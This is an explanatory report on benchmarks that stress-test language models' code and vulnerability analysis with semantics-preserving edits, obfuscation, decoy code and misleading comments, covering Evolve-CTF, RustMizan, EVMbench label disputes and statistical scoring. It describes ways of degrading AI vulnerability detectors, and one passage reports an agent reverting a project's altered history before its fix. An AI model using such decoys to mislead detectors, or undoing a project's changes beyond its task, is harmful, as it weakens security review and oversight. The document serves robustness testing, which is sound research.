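The order of the changes matters because one change can undo another or make another possible. If a tester adds a false comment and then deletes all comments, the false comment disappears, but it stays if the tester deletes the comments first. In an example from Rao and colleagues, splitting a compound condition created an `elif` branch that was not in the original program, and a later change could then break up that branch.

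The tester also has to limit how much code the combined variant gains. Suppose each change inserts five new lines at a tenth of the program's existing lines. The first change expands a 100-line program to 150 lines, and the second is applied to a tenth of those 150, which can include lines the first one added. After four changes the program has about 500 lines, and a model may fail on it only because of its length. A fixed insertion budget, based on the size of the original program, prevents this growth.

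### Evolve-CTF

Evolve-CTF, the tool behind the hacking puzzles described earlier, builds such a tree. Honarvar and colleagues, from Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published it in February 2026. The 16 Python puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, come from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. In one, the agent gets an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it, and must reverse the encryption to recover the secret "flag".

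The researchers chose challenges that several 2025 models could already solve reliably, so the scores had room to fall. They then tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four of the models also ran with reasoning set to high, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version of each challenge five times, for a total of 24,960 attempts. An attempt ended in failure after 200,000 tokens or three wrong flags.

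The 24 versions of a challenge come from three choices: which code to insert (nothing, one of four kinds, or all four), whether to rename everything first, and whether to run an external obfuscator afterwards. The obfuscator comes last because it compresses the file, which rules out further editing. The version with all four kinds splits a fixed budget equally among them, so it is about as long as a version with only one kind.

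Each challenge has a stored solution that recovers the flag, and the tool used this solution to confirm that every version could still be solved.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all challenges and configurations.

| Inserted code | No other change | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
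| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models are not fooled by misleading comments, but the comments they inserted were meaningless strings or generic programming remarks. The 97.0% figure is therefore weak evidence of how models handle comments that make a specific false claim about the code.

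Renaming lowered scores by less than one point on its own, but by 7 points when added to the loops and 8 when added to all four insertions. This may be because the original names had helped the models tell real code from inserted code. The tool drew the new names from the same kinds of source as many of the names in the inserted code, so renaming would make the real and inserted code look much more alike.

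The obfuscator lowered success rates so much that adding other changes made little further difference. The 90% confidence intervals for all 12 obfuscated versions overlap. Their averages also can't fall much lower, because in three of the 16 challenges the agent only has to run the supplied program, which works however unreadable the code is. If the agents always solved those three, that alone would give an average of about 19%, and the obfuscator's average of 28.4% would mean that they succeeded in only about 12% of attempts on the other 13 challenges.

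*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) combined up to six obfuscations in a different task, in which models including DeepSeek-R1 had to restore readable code. Performance followed a similar pattern, falling quickly at first and then levelling off.

### More than the sum of its parts

The four insertions together reduced the solve rate from 98.0% to 64.0%. To judge whether that is more than one would expect, suppose that each insertion independently removes a fixed share of the successes. Loops leave 88.5/98.0 of them, conditionals 95.1/98.0, and so on. The expected solve rate is then

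98.0% × (88.5/98.0) × (95.1/98.0) × (94.3/98.0) × (97.0/98.0) ≈ 82%.

Dividing by 98.0 matters because the agents failed on 2% of attempts even without any change. Multiplying the four raw rates would count those failures four times and give 77%.

The observed 64% is 18 points below the expected figure, even though the combined version contains less of each insertion than the separate versions do. Leaving out the three trivial challenges, again assuming that agents always solved them, widens the gap to 22 points, with 78% expected and 56% observed.

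The tree can't show which insertions are responsible, because the version with all four is a direct child of the original (or of the renamed original), with no versions in between that contain two or three kinds. Honarvar and colleagues left these out to keep the experiment manageable. The four insertions can occur in 65 sequences, counting shorter ones and the empty one, and optional renaming and obfuscation would raise that to 260 versions of every challenge.

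### Running out of tokens

Of the failed attempts, 97.9% ended because the agent used up its 200,000 tokens. Only 1.1% ended because the agent submitted three wrong flags, and the remaining 1% reached a limit on messages. Honarvar and colleagues infer that the changes made the agents work harder rather than reason badly.

About 85% of the failures were on obfuscated versions, so the 97.9% mostly describes those. But so few failures had other causes that, even if all of these had occurred on the two unobfuscated versions with all four insertions, running out of tokens would still account for more than 70% of the failures on those two versions.

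A token limit alone can make a combination of changes look harder than their separate effects would predict. Suppose an agent needs 80,000 tokens to solve the original, and each of four insertions adds 35,000. A version with one insertion then needs 115,000 tokens, and the version with all four needs 220,000. If the limit falls between those totals, the agent will solve every version with one insertion and fail on the version with all four. The independence calculation would predict a solve rate of 100% for the combination, but the observed rate would be zero, even though the combination was not especially confusing.

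The records of tool use fit this explanation. Across all configurations, agents used tools 4,440 times on the original challenges, 4,535 times after renaming and 8,776 times on the version with all four insertions. Much of the increase came from searching. Agents used the search command `grep` at most 26 times on the originals and 1,786 times on the combined version. In one attempt, DeepSeek V3.2 searched for the functions that convert between text and numbers, then printed only the lines around a match.

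The paper also gives averages per attempt, which come from a slightly different count. The four separate insertions added about 4.5 tool calls in total, while the combined version added 4.8 with only about as much inserted code as one of the four.

An agent that runs out of tokens may have understood the code and needed more time, or it may have had no idea how the program works and kept searching until the limit stopped it. The solve rates measure effort and understanding together, and the only way to separate them is to rerun the failures with more tokens.

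Cost kept Honarvar and colleagues from doing this. Their token limit was well above what the original challenges required but small by the standards of other security tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls a limit of 2.5 million tokens, more than 12 times theirs, "relatively low". In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, around 8% of tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one unnamed model's performance on Cybench.

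Extra reasoning also made little difference in Evolve-CTF. High reasoning improved GPT-5.1's position relative to the other configurations, barely affected Kimi K2, and slightly worsened the positions of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max. Reasoning uses tokens, so under a fixed limit it may leave fewer for the search.

### When effects overlap

A later experiment on real vulnerabilities found the opposite pattern. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents could produce an input that triggers a known flaw in C or C++ software. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, reportedly succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code. Its average success rate fell to 34.4% with one of three changes, 26.7% with two and 20.0% with all three.

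The same independence calculation predicts about 10% for all three changes, half the observed rate. The effects therefore overlapped, as one would expect if some tasks were fragile and others robust, since an agent that already fails a task because of one change can't fail it again because of another. However, the rates for combined changes are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests a small sample of ten tasks with three attempts each. If so, the difference between 26.7% and 20.0% is only two attempts.

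The failures also differed. In a sample of 109 failed attempts, mostly or entirely on code with single changes, the agent ran out of budget in only 20%. In the other 80%, it submitted an input that didn't trigger the flaw. Quadrupling the budget still left a gap of about 20 points between the original and the altered code. For this model and these tasks, the agent mainly had trouble understanding the code, which a larger budget would not have fixed.

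Combined changes can also have much smaller effects. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built each variant from three changes drawn at random from a list of 14. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 or Qwen 3.6-27B then had to fix reported problems in real software projects. Across 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, the largest average loss was 6.7 percentage points, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Effort rose more widely, and among successful runs the cost per run increased by up to 22.9%.

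Drawing changes at random gives a fair picture of how an agent copes with a mixture of them, but it doesn't provide the parent-and-child comparisons that would explain a particular failure. The researchers also had to limit the number of decoys, because agents that encountered too many often recognized the alterations and restored the earlier version of the code. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found the changes in the project's history and reversed them all before starting the fix.

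### Comments, names and a lost answer key

With only two changes, a tester can test every combination. *Robustez de LLMs na Detecção de Vulnerabilidades em Contratos Inteligentes* (Alves and Henriques, 2026) altered 143 smart contracts by removing the comments, renaming the identifiers, or doing both. Four open-weight models looked for the 207 labelled flaws, with three runs of each version. A model got credit only for naming both the right type of flaw and the exact line. The table shows the average F1.

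| Model | Original | Renamed | No comments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.757 | 0.684 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The models' scores fell by 89 to 99.5% when Alves and Henriques removed the comments, perhaps largely because the comments in this dataset include markers that label the vulnerabilities. On the original contracts, a model could score well by copying the markers, which would also explain why the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest score. The fall is therefore poor evidence about the value of ordinary comments.

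The models often pointed to blank or neighbouring lines, which caused part of the loss independently of either change. When Alves and Henriques numbered each line and ran the altered versions again, the models recovered about half of the lost F1. GPT-OSS-120B's F1, for example, rose from 0.056 to 0.410 on contracts without comments.

The results for unnumbered contracts can't show whether the two changes reinforce each other, because the scores are already so close to zero that renaming can hardly lower them. On the numbered contracts without comments, renaming lowered F1 by a further 6 to 19%. Alves and Henriques report no score for the numbered originals, so there is no matching figure for how much renaming lowers F1 when the comments are kept.

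## Checking that the vulnerability is still there

Any edit to a sample could remove the vulnerability. "Not vulnerable" would then be the right answer, but the benchmark would record a downgrade for a model that read the code correctly. Builders therefore have to check that each variant is still vulnerable before they test a model on it.

### Behaviour, vulnerability and label

A builder has to preserve the program's behaviour, its vulnerability and the accuracy of its label. An edit can preserve one of these and break another:

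| Edit to `save_name` | Defined behaviour | Vulnerability | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a comment above `strcpy` | same | still there | wrong line |
| Rename the function `f1` | same | still there | wrong function |
| Add a length check | same | gone | wrong verdict |
| Print "Stored" instead of "Saved" | different | still there | still right |

The length check is the one in the patched twin, which fixes the memory error without changing any defined behaviour.

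This problem mainly affects C, C++ and the parts of Rust programs that bypass the compiler's safety checks. A missing privilege check is different because the program's behaviour is defined. The program shows an administrator's page to any ordinary user who requests it, and an edit that preserves behaviour on every input must preserve that too. But nobody can test every input, and a test suite may well leave out the ones an attacker would choose.

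Label errors are easier to fix but easier to overlook. Suppose the builder inserts three lines above the flaw and forgets to change the label from line 3 to line 6. A model that correctly answers "line 6" then gets no credit for the location, so its score falls after the edit, just as it would if the new lines had caused a wrong answer.

### What the common checks miss

The weakest check is parsing, which confirms only that the code follows the grammar of its language. It can miss a variable that the builder renamed in one place but not another. In Python, that mistake may cause an error only when the line runs.

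A C compiler catches the half-finished renaming, but it accepts both the patched version and the original. Compiling can also miss broken connections between programs. Smart contracts on Ethereum call each other's functions using a short code derived from the function's name and the types of its inputs. *Following Devils' Footprint* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a renaming option in the obfuscator BiAn changed names that other contracts relied on, so the codes no longer matched. Each contract may still compile on its own even though the calls between them fail. If a flaw depends on such a call, an attacker can no longer reach it, even though its code is still in the file.

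The project's existing tests can reveal broken calls. But the vulnerable program normally passed those tests, so they probably don't include an input that exposes the flaw. For example, tests of `save_name` with ordinary names would pass on the original, the patched twin and every correct variant.

A builder can also generate thousands of inputs and compare the outputs of the two versions. This catches mistakes that a small test suite misses, such as a rewritten loop that stops one step early. For a memory error, however, inputs with defined behaviour can't show whether the flaw is present. Results from inputs with undefined behaviour are hard to interpret, because the original may crash, print the whole name or print garbage, depending on the compiler and on what lies next to `buf` in memory.

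A static analyser looks for the vulnerability directly, without running the code. Its main weakness is that it misses many flaws. Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models*, ran three analysers on 32 contracts, each with a flaw that a person had confirmed. Thirteen of the contracts used old versions of the Solidity language that none of the analysers could process.

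On the other 19 contracts, the published recall (the share of real flaws found) ranges from 58 to 71%. The upper figure is probably too high. Each analyser's correct reports, false alarms and misses add up to 19, which suggests that a contract with a false alarm did not also count as a miss. Every contract had a real flaw, so the analysers found 11, 11 and 12 of the 19, or 58 to 63%.

If a builder discards every variant that an analyser can't confirm is vulnerable, the benchmark will contain only flaws that analysers can find. Obfuscation may also stop the analyser from detecting a flaw, so a missing warning doesn't prove that the flaw is gone.

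A human reviewer can judge whether an attacker could use the flaw, but reviewers make mistakes and their time is expensive. Migliaccio and colleagues relied on one evaluator, so they couldn't measure whether a second would have agreed. When OpenAI reviewed suspect tasks in a coding benchmark, five experienced engineers examined each task, first judging it independently. It would be hard to afford the same review for the thousands of files that GPT-4o rewrote for Li and colleagues.

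### Running the witness input

The most direct check is to run the variant on its witness input, which for `save_name` is the 20-letter name. A normal run can miss the overflow, because the five extra bytes may land in memory that nothing else uses, and the program then prints the name and exits as usual.

The builder therefore also needs a memory-error detector, such as AddressSanitizer, which comes with the most common C compilers. It surrounds each buffer with memory that the program must not access. If the program accesses that memory, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports the error.

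Suppose a builder asks a language model to rename everything in `save_name`, and the model returns this:

```c
void f1(const char *v1) {
    char v2[16];
    snprintf(v2, sizeof(v2), "%s", v1);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", v2);
}
```

The model has also replaced `strcpy` with `snprintf`, which never writes more bytes than its second argument allows. The new version copies at most 15 characters and a zero byte, so the flaw is gone. The code compiles and gives the same output as before for short names. A builder who checked only these two things would keep the label "vulnerable, CWE-120, line 3" for a safe function.

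The witness exposes the mistake:

| Version | Result for `Ada` | Result for the 20-letter witness | Is the flaw there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | prints the name | overflow on line 3 | yes |
| Unused branch | prints the name | overflow on line 6 | yes |
| Patched twin | prints the name | returns early, no overflow | no |
| `snprintf` version | prints the name | prints 15 letters, no overflow | no |
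| Buffer of 32 bytes | prints the name | prints 20 letters, no overflow | yes |

The last row shows a different accident. An earlier variant wrote the buffer's size as `(40 - 8) / 2`, and leaving out the division would make it 32 bytes. The witness needs only 21 bytes, so the detector finds nothing, but a name of 32 letters would still overflow. A missing report shows that something has changed but doesn't prove that the flaw is gone, so the builder has to inspect the variant or try a longer name.

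The builder should also apply the same edits to the patched twin and run the witness on the result. If the detector reports an overflow, either the patch never worked or the edits introduced a new flaw. Both versions should pass the ordinary tests. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar pair of conditions for grading repairs in EVMbench, a benchmark of smart-contract vulnerabilities. The original tests must still pass after the repair, and tests that exploit the flaw must fail.

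A detector's report also has to match the label, because an overflow in a badly written decoy would stop the program too. For flaws that aren't memory errors, the builder needs a different sign of success, such as an ordinary user receiving the administrator's page. Evolve-CTF uses stored solutions to check its hacking puzzles, where success means recovering the flag.

Many datasets can't support a witness test because they contain code fragments that don't compile. Before running the test, the builder has to restore the missing parts of the program and find an input that reaches the flaw.

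### Edits that are safe by construction

Even a successful witness test covers only one input. No checker can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave the same.

To see why, take any program Q and write two more. Program A runs Q with its output hidden and then prints "done". Program B loops forever and prints nothing. A and B behave the same only if Q never finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

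Builders can still prove that some edits leave the vulnerability in place. After adding a comment or renaming a local variable, they can compile both versions with the same settings and without debugging information, then compare the machine code. If it is identical, the two programs do the same thing on every input, including inputs for which C defines no behaviour, so the overflow must still be there.

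An edit that changes the machine code must follow a rule that is correct in every case where the tool applies it. For example, if a tool turns a C `for` loop into a `while` loop, a `continue` statement in the body can skip the step that advances the counter, and the loop may never end. The tool should either handle that case or leave the loop unchanged.

### RustMizan

*RustMizan* (July 2026) relies on edits of this kind. Its 42 vulnerabilities come from a public database of security advisories for Rust packages. Two reviewers independently identified the type and location of each one and resolved any differences. The builders then prepared samples by hand in up to three sizes: the whole package, the file with the flaw, and the function with the flaw, each with whatever else it needed to compile. For the 35 vulnerabilities with a patch, they did the same with the fixed code. This produced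 173 samples that compile, 95 of them vulnerable.

The edits use standard Rust tools instead of a language model. One tool reformats the code, others rewrite loops and conditions using the program's parsed structure, and another renames a symbol everywhere it occurs in the project. The builders applied every edit to a separate set of well-tested packages and confirmed that the packages still passed their tests. If an edit to a benchmark sample fails, the software restores the previous version.

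*RustMizan* updates the labels in three ways, depending on the edit:

- **Markers.** Before reformatting or inserting code, the software places a unique comment above each vulnerable line. The comment moves with the line, and the software reads its new position and deletes it.
- **Matching text.** The tools that rewrite loops discard comments, so the software searches for the exact text of the vulnerable line instead. If the same text occurs more than once in a file, it leaves that file unedited. This happened in 29 of the 173 samples.
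- **A list of renamed symbols.** Renaming changes the text of a line, so the software records each old and new name, updates the labels and checks that the line is where it should be.

In the running example, a marker would move with `strcpy` from line 3 to line 6, and the list would change the function's label from `save_name` to `f1`.

These methods give strong evidence that the labels are in the right place, but there is less direct evidence that each vulnerability still works. Ordinary packages still pass their tests after being altered, which shows that the tools preserve the tested behaviour, but the builders don't report running a witness on every altered sample.

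The builders did run two analysis tools on the unaltered code, each on one vulnerability at all three sizes. Kani, which checks all inputs up to a set limit, found an out-of-bounds write before the patch and no longer found it afterwards. RAPx found that a program released the same memory twice. After the patch, it still warned that this could happen if an earlier call failed. The builders treat both results as confirmation of their labels, but if that warning is right, the patched sample may not be entirely safe.

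Each of the four models analysed every sample once in its original form and once in each of three altered forms. The table leaves out the third altered form, which used changes specific to Rust and had little effect on average.

| Model | Correct verdicts on originals | Line F1, originals | Line F1, neutral changes | Line F1, misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 23.2 | 19.7 | 12.8 |
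| GPT 5.4 | 64% | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 23.1 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56% | 20.2 | 25.2 | 14.7 |
| Average | 61% | 21.0 | 20.5 | 15.4 |

The builders describe all four detection rates as well above chance, but Qwen 3.6 Plus got only two more samples right than it would have by always answering "vulnerable". Its margin is this small partly because it failed to return an answer in a readable format for about a tenth of the samples, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro.

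Misleading changes lowered the average line F1 from 21.0 to 15.4, a relative fall of about 27%. The builders attribute this to misleading comments and names, but the software also removes all existing comments first, and these may have contained useful information. The neutral versions have lost their comments too, so they make a fairer baseline. Compared with them, the average fall is 25%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro loses only one point while Qwen 3.6 Plus loses more than ten. With one run per sample, some of that variation could be chance.

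The misleading changes also include blocks of code that never become part of the compiled program. In one published example, the block writes 128 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. This report calls such blocks decoys. A model that reports a decoy's lines as vulnerable gets a lower F1, even if it ignores every false comment. The 27% therefore measures the combined effect of false comments, reassuring names and decoys.

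Using the label to place the edits can also give away the flaw's location. *RustMizan* inserts comments and code around the vulnerable lines and renames symbols within ten lines of them. The new names follow recognizable patterns, such as `fn_1_abc123` or `safe_fn_1`, so a model could use them to guess where the flaw is. Spreading the same edits across the whole file would remove that clue.

Line F1 was much higher on single functions, the smallest samples, than on whole packages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.4 on single functions and 17.9 on whole packages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.3 and 16.6. The builders attribute this to the narrower context, but the two groups don't cover exactly the same vulnerabilities, since there are 77 whole-package samples and only 57 single-function ones.

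### Edits made by language models

Conservative tools can make only the edits that someone has programmed. Rao and colleagues chose a language model for CodeMorph because it can adapt a change to the surrounding code and work in several programming languages, but its edits needed much more checking.

In CodeMorph, a version of GPT-4 made each edit. The edited code had to compile, or pass a syntax check if it was in Python. At least two of three other models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then had to classify it as equivalent in meaning to the code before the edit. Rao and colleagues then checked all the altered programs by hand and sent any faulty ones back for another attempt.

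The manual check of 20 programs per language found four faulty programs in Java and up to three in each of the other four languages. Rao and colleagues describe this as high accuracy, but one in five of the Java programs was wrong despite the compiler and the vote. Each program had gone through a series of edits, so the error rate for a single edit was probably lower.

CodeMorph tests code completion, so it has no vulnerability to preserve. In a security benchmark, though, some of its 26 changes could fix a flaw without changing the program's normal output. Examples include checking a function's arguments, handling errors and splitting large loops to prevent memory crashes.

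Migliaccio and colleagues aimed instead to plant new flaws in safe contracts. They began with 14 real smart contracts in which nine analysers had found nothing. They used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to identify which of 49 types of flaw would fit each contract, then an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to make the edits. This produced 997 contracts, but only 193 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

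| Check | Contracts left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and runs | 150 of 193 | 78% |
| Has the intended flaw and follows the editing rules | 89 of 150 | 59% |
| Otherwise behaves as before | 44 of 89 | 49% |
| An attacker could exploit the flaw | 32 of 44 | 73% |

Of the 150 contracts that compiled and ran, 118 failed a later check. A benchmark that relied only on the compiler and a quick run would have included all 118. Some of the rejected edits removed unrelated security checks, and one type of failure left a contract whose `Kill` function no longer shut it down.

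The 17% survival rate doesn't apply to renaming or reformatting, because planting a flaw is harder than leaving an existing one in place. The model that planted the flaws was also small. When the researchers gave the task to Claude Sonnet 5, 9 of its 25 candidates (36%) passed. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the task, not the size of the model. The test can't establish this, because it used only three simple contracts and the two rates aren't directly comparable.

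The researchers also had Llama 3 mark each new flaw with the comment "VULN HERE" so that they could find it. A builder has to delete such markers before testing a model because they reveal the answer, as the comments in Alves and Henriques's contracts probably did.

### Wrong labels in the source dataset

All these checks compare a variant with its original. If the original never had the flaw, a perfect variant won't have it either, and both will carry the same wrong label.

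A dispute over EVMbench shows how this can happen even in a carefully prepared benchmark. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 with 120 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes adapting existing exploit tests or writing new ones. Yukseloglu's *EVMbench* (2026) adds that each task has an "answer key" to verify that it is solvable.

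In March, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of the dataset and concluded that four vulnerabilities labelled "high severity" didn't exist. According to one label, an attacker can drain deposits by making a subtraction go below zero and wrap around to a huge number. Old versions of Solidity allowed this, but the contract uses a version that cancels the transaction instead. According to another label, a user can cancel an order twice and get two refunds. OpenZeppelin points out that the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails.

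In a third case, the labeled vulnerability is that an attacker can withdraw the same funds repeatedly before the contract updates its records. According to OpenZeppelin, the demonstration only reads an outdated balance partway through the withdrawal. It doesn't show that the repeated withdrawals succeed, and the contract would reverse them all. A witness therefore has to produce the harm itself, such as stolen money, not just a suspicious intermediate state.

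OpenZeppelin blames the uneven quality of public data, particularly findings from audit contests, but that explanation doesn't fit these four cases well. All four concern contracts for Tempo, a payments blockchain, and OpenAI says those scenarios came from Tempo's own security audits, so they are weak evidence about the contest findings that make up most of the benchmark. OpenZeppelin also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it audits contracts for a living and is developing its own AI security tools, but anyone can check its technical arguments against the code.

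OpenAI's page now gives the number of vulnerabilities as 117 but doesn't explain the change, so it is unclear whether it was related to the dispute. Peng and colleagues noticed slightly different figures in a later version of the EVMbench paper, but judged that the differences didn't affect their conclusions.

Every variant made from a mislabelled contract carries the same wrong label. If a builder makes eight versions of a safe contract labelled "vulnerable", a model that correctly classifies them all as safe gets eight answers marked wrong. Another model may get all eight marked right because it has memorised the mistaken finding from a published audit, and it will then appear robust because its answers are consistent. Running the witness on the original before making any variants would catch the error while it affected only one sample.

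## Scoring the results and deciding what they show

Most benchmarks report a model's accuracy before and after a change. The two figures can be almost equal even when many individual answers have changed, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, upgrades were nearly as common as downgrades.

### One table, several scores

Suppose a model reviews 200 vulnerable samples in their original form and in three variants: one renamed, one with an unused branch and one with a false comment. These numbers are invented:

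| Original | Renamed variant | Samples | Right on all three variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 90 | 60 |
| right | wrong | 30 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 22 | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | 58 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 68 |

The model gets 120 of the originals right (60%) and 112 of the renamed variants (56%). The same table gives four different scores:

- **Net change:** (22 − 30) / 200 = −4 percentage points.
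- **Originally correct answers lost:** 30 / 120 = 25%.
- **Results that changed in either direction:** (30 + 22) / 200 = 26%.
- **Samples right on every variant:** 68 / 200 = 34%.

In *ReCode*, Wang and colleagues introduced the last of these as a worst-case measure called Robust Pass. They also defined Robust Drop, the gap between ordinary and worst-case accuracy as a share of ordinary accuracy. Here, Robust Drop is (60 − 34) / 60, or 43%.

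A worst-case score can be low even when a model gets most versions of the code right. The largest model in *ReCode*, CodeGen-16B from 2022, correctly completed 54.9% of half-written Python functions in one set, but only 15.9% when it had to succeed under every change to the code's syntax. That category has six kinds of change with five versions each, so a model may have to succeed up to 30 times on one function. A model that independently got each version right 95% of the time would pass all 30 only 21% of the time.

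Two worst-case scores are comparable only if they use the same number of variants. One faulty variant can also make a whole sample count as a failure, and human annotators judged that only about 90% of *ReCode*'s altered prompts fully kept their meaning. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds a more lenient score that requires success on only some of the five versions.

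Despite these problems, worst-case scores are worth reporting. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) found that a detector's good results on unaltered code don't guarantee good results on altered code.

### Is a four-point fall more than chance?

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a net change like the one in the table could be chance. It leaves out the 148 samples on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. If renaming has no net effect, each of the other 52 is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 52 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 22.

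With L losses and G gains, the test calculates

z = (L − G) / √(L + G) = (30 − 22) / √52 ≈ 1.11.

A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. A z of 1.11 gives a p-value of about 0.27, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about 27% of such tests even if renaming had no net effect. The four-point fall is therefore not significant.

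With 52 changed results, the model would have to lose 34 answers and gain 18, a net fall of eight points, for the change to be significant. But if it lost eight answers and gained none, a four-point fall would have a p-value below 0.01. Average scores don't show how many answers were lost and gained, so a benchmark should publish the two counts separately.

McNemar's test has several versions, which can disagree when few results change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them. They advise against the "exact" version because it misses too many real effects, and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

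The choice matters for Thornton's study of false comments. The p-value of 0.063 for five flaws lost and none gained comes from the exact version, while mid-p gives 0.031, which is significant. With mid-p, Thornton's benchmark could therefore detect a smaller effect than the published calculation suggests, although none of its main comparisons would become significant.

McNemar's test also doesn't measure stability. If a model loses 60 correct answers and gains 60 others, z is zero even though 120 of its results changed.

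### Running the original more than once

Some of the 52 changes might have happened even if the code had not been edited. Suppose the model always gets 100 of the 200 originals right, never gets 60 of them right, and gets the other 40 right half the time. It will get about 120 right in one run. In a second run on the same code, it will lose about 10 of those and gain about 10 others. Those 10 losses are about 8% of its original correct answers, so about a third of the 25% loss in the table could be ordinary variation.

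Models do vary this much in practice. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that none of the models it tested, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, gave consistent results over three identical runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of the image library Pillow with GPT-5 mini. On average, three of those scans combined produced 76% of the findings from all ten.

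Some findings also vary more between runs than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, compared models' reports with those of Snyk's own analysis tool over five identical scans. Of the findings that matched the tool's, 85% appeared in every scan, compared with 14% of the others. A benchmark of obvious flaws may therefore need fewer repeated runs than one of subtle flaws.

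Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

A different set of samples would have given a different score (data variance), and the model may also answer the same sample differently on another run (prediction variance). Averaging each sample's score over K runs divides the prediction variance by K but leaves the data variance unchanged.

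Wang estimates how far apart two models must score to be significantly different on a test with 164 questions, when each gets about half of them right. If the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions, the difference must be 11 percentage points. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to comparing one model's results on two versions of the same code.

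Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable but hides how close each decision was, so it does not replace repeated runs. If a model gives "vulnerable" only a slightly higher probability than "not vulnerable", even adding a blank line may change its answer. A tester can check for this by including a trivial edit as a control and counting how many answers it changes.

### Renaming that raised the average

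*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, September 2026) reports lost answers separately from the average. The task comes from chip design. A model reads a short hardware description and writes formal conditions stating when each assignment in it happens. A program then checks whether each condition is logically equivalent to the reference answer.

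The test used 40 descriptions containing 295 assignments and made three kinds of change. The first reversed the order of conditions, so that `a && b && c` became `c && b && a`. The second replaced names with neutral ones such as `id_000`, and the third added redundant parentheses.

| Model | Change | Net change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Order | −2.9 points | 9.7% |
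| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Names | −1.0 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Parentheses | −11.2 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Order | +5.0 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Names | +9.8 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Parentheses | −4.1 | 27.0% |

Average accuracy can rise even when a model loses many correct answers. Renaming raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy from 53.9% to 63.7%. The model gained 60 correct answers but lost 31 of its original 159, or 19.5%.

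Even the rise is uncertain. McNemar's test on 60 gains and 31 losses gives a p-value of about 0.002, but it wrongly assumes that the 295 results are independent. A model handles all the assignments in one description together, so one misreading can cause several errors. Aditi therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole descriptions. The resulting 95% interval for the change runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points, which includes zero. Of the six net changes, only Qwen's 11.2-point fall has an interval that excludes zero.

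A vulnerability benchmark has the same problem if it makes eight variants of each function and counts them as eight independent samples.

Aditi read 30 of the lost answers and found that all were genuine failures, although two had errors in output format rather than logic. The study ran each version only once, at a temperature of zero, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed between runs of the same version. Both models are small and far behind the best models of late 2026. Aditi declines to say what caused the changes.

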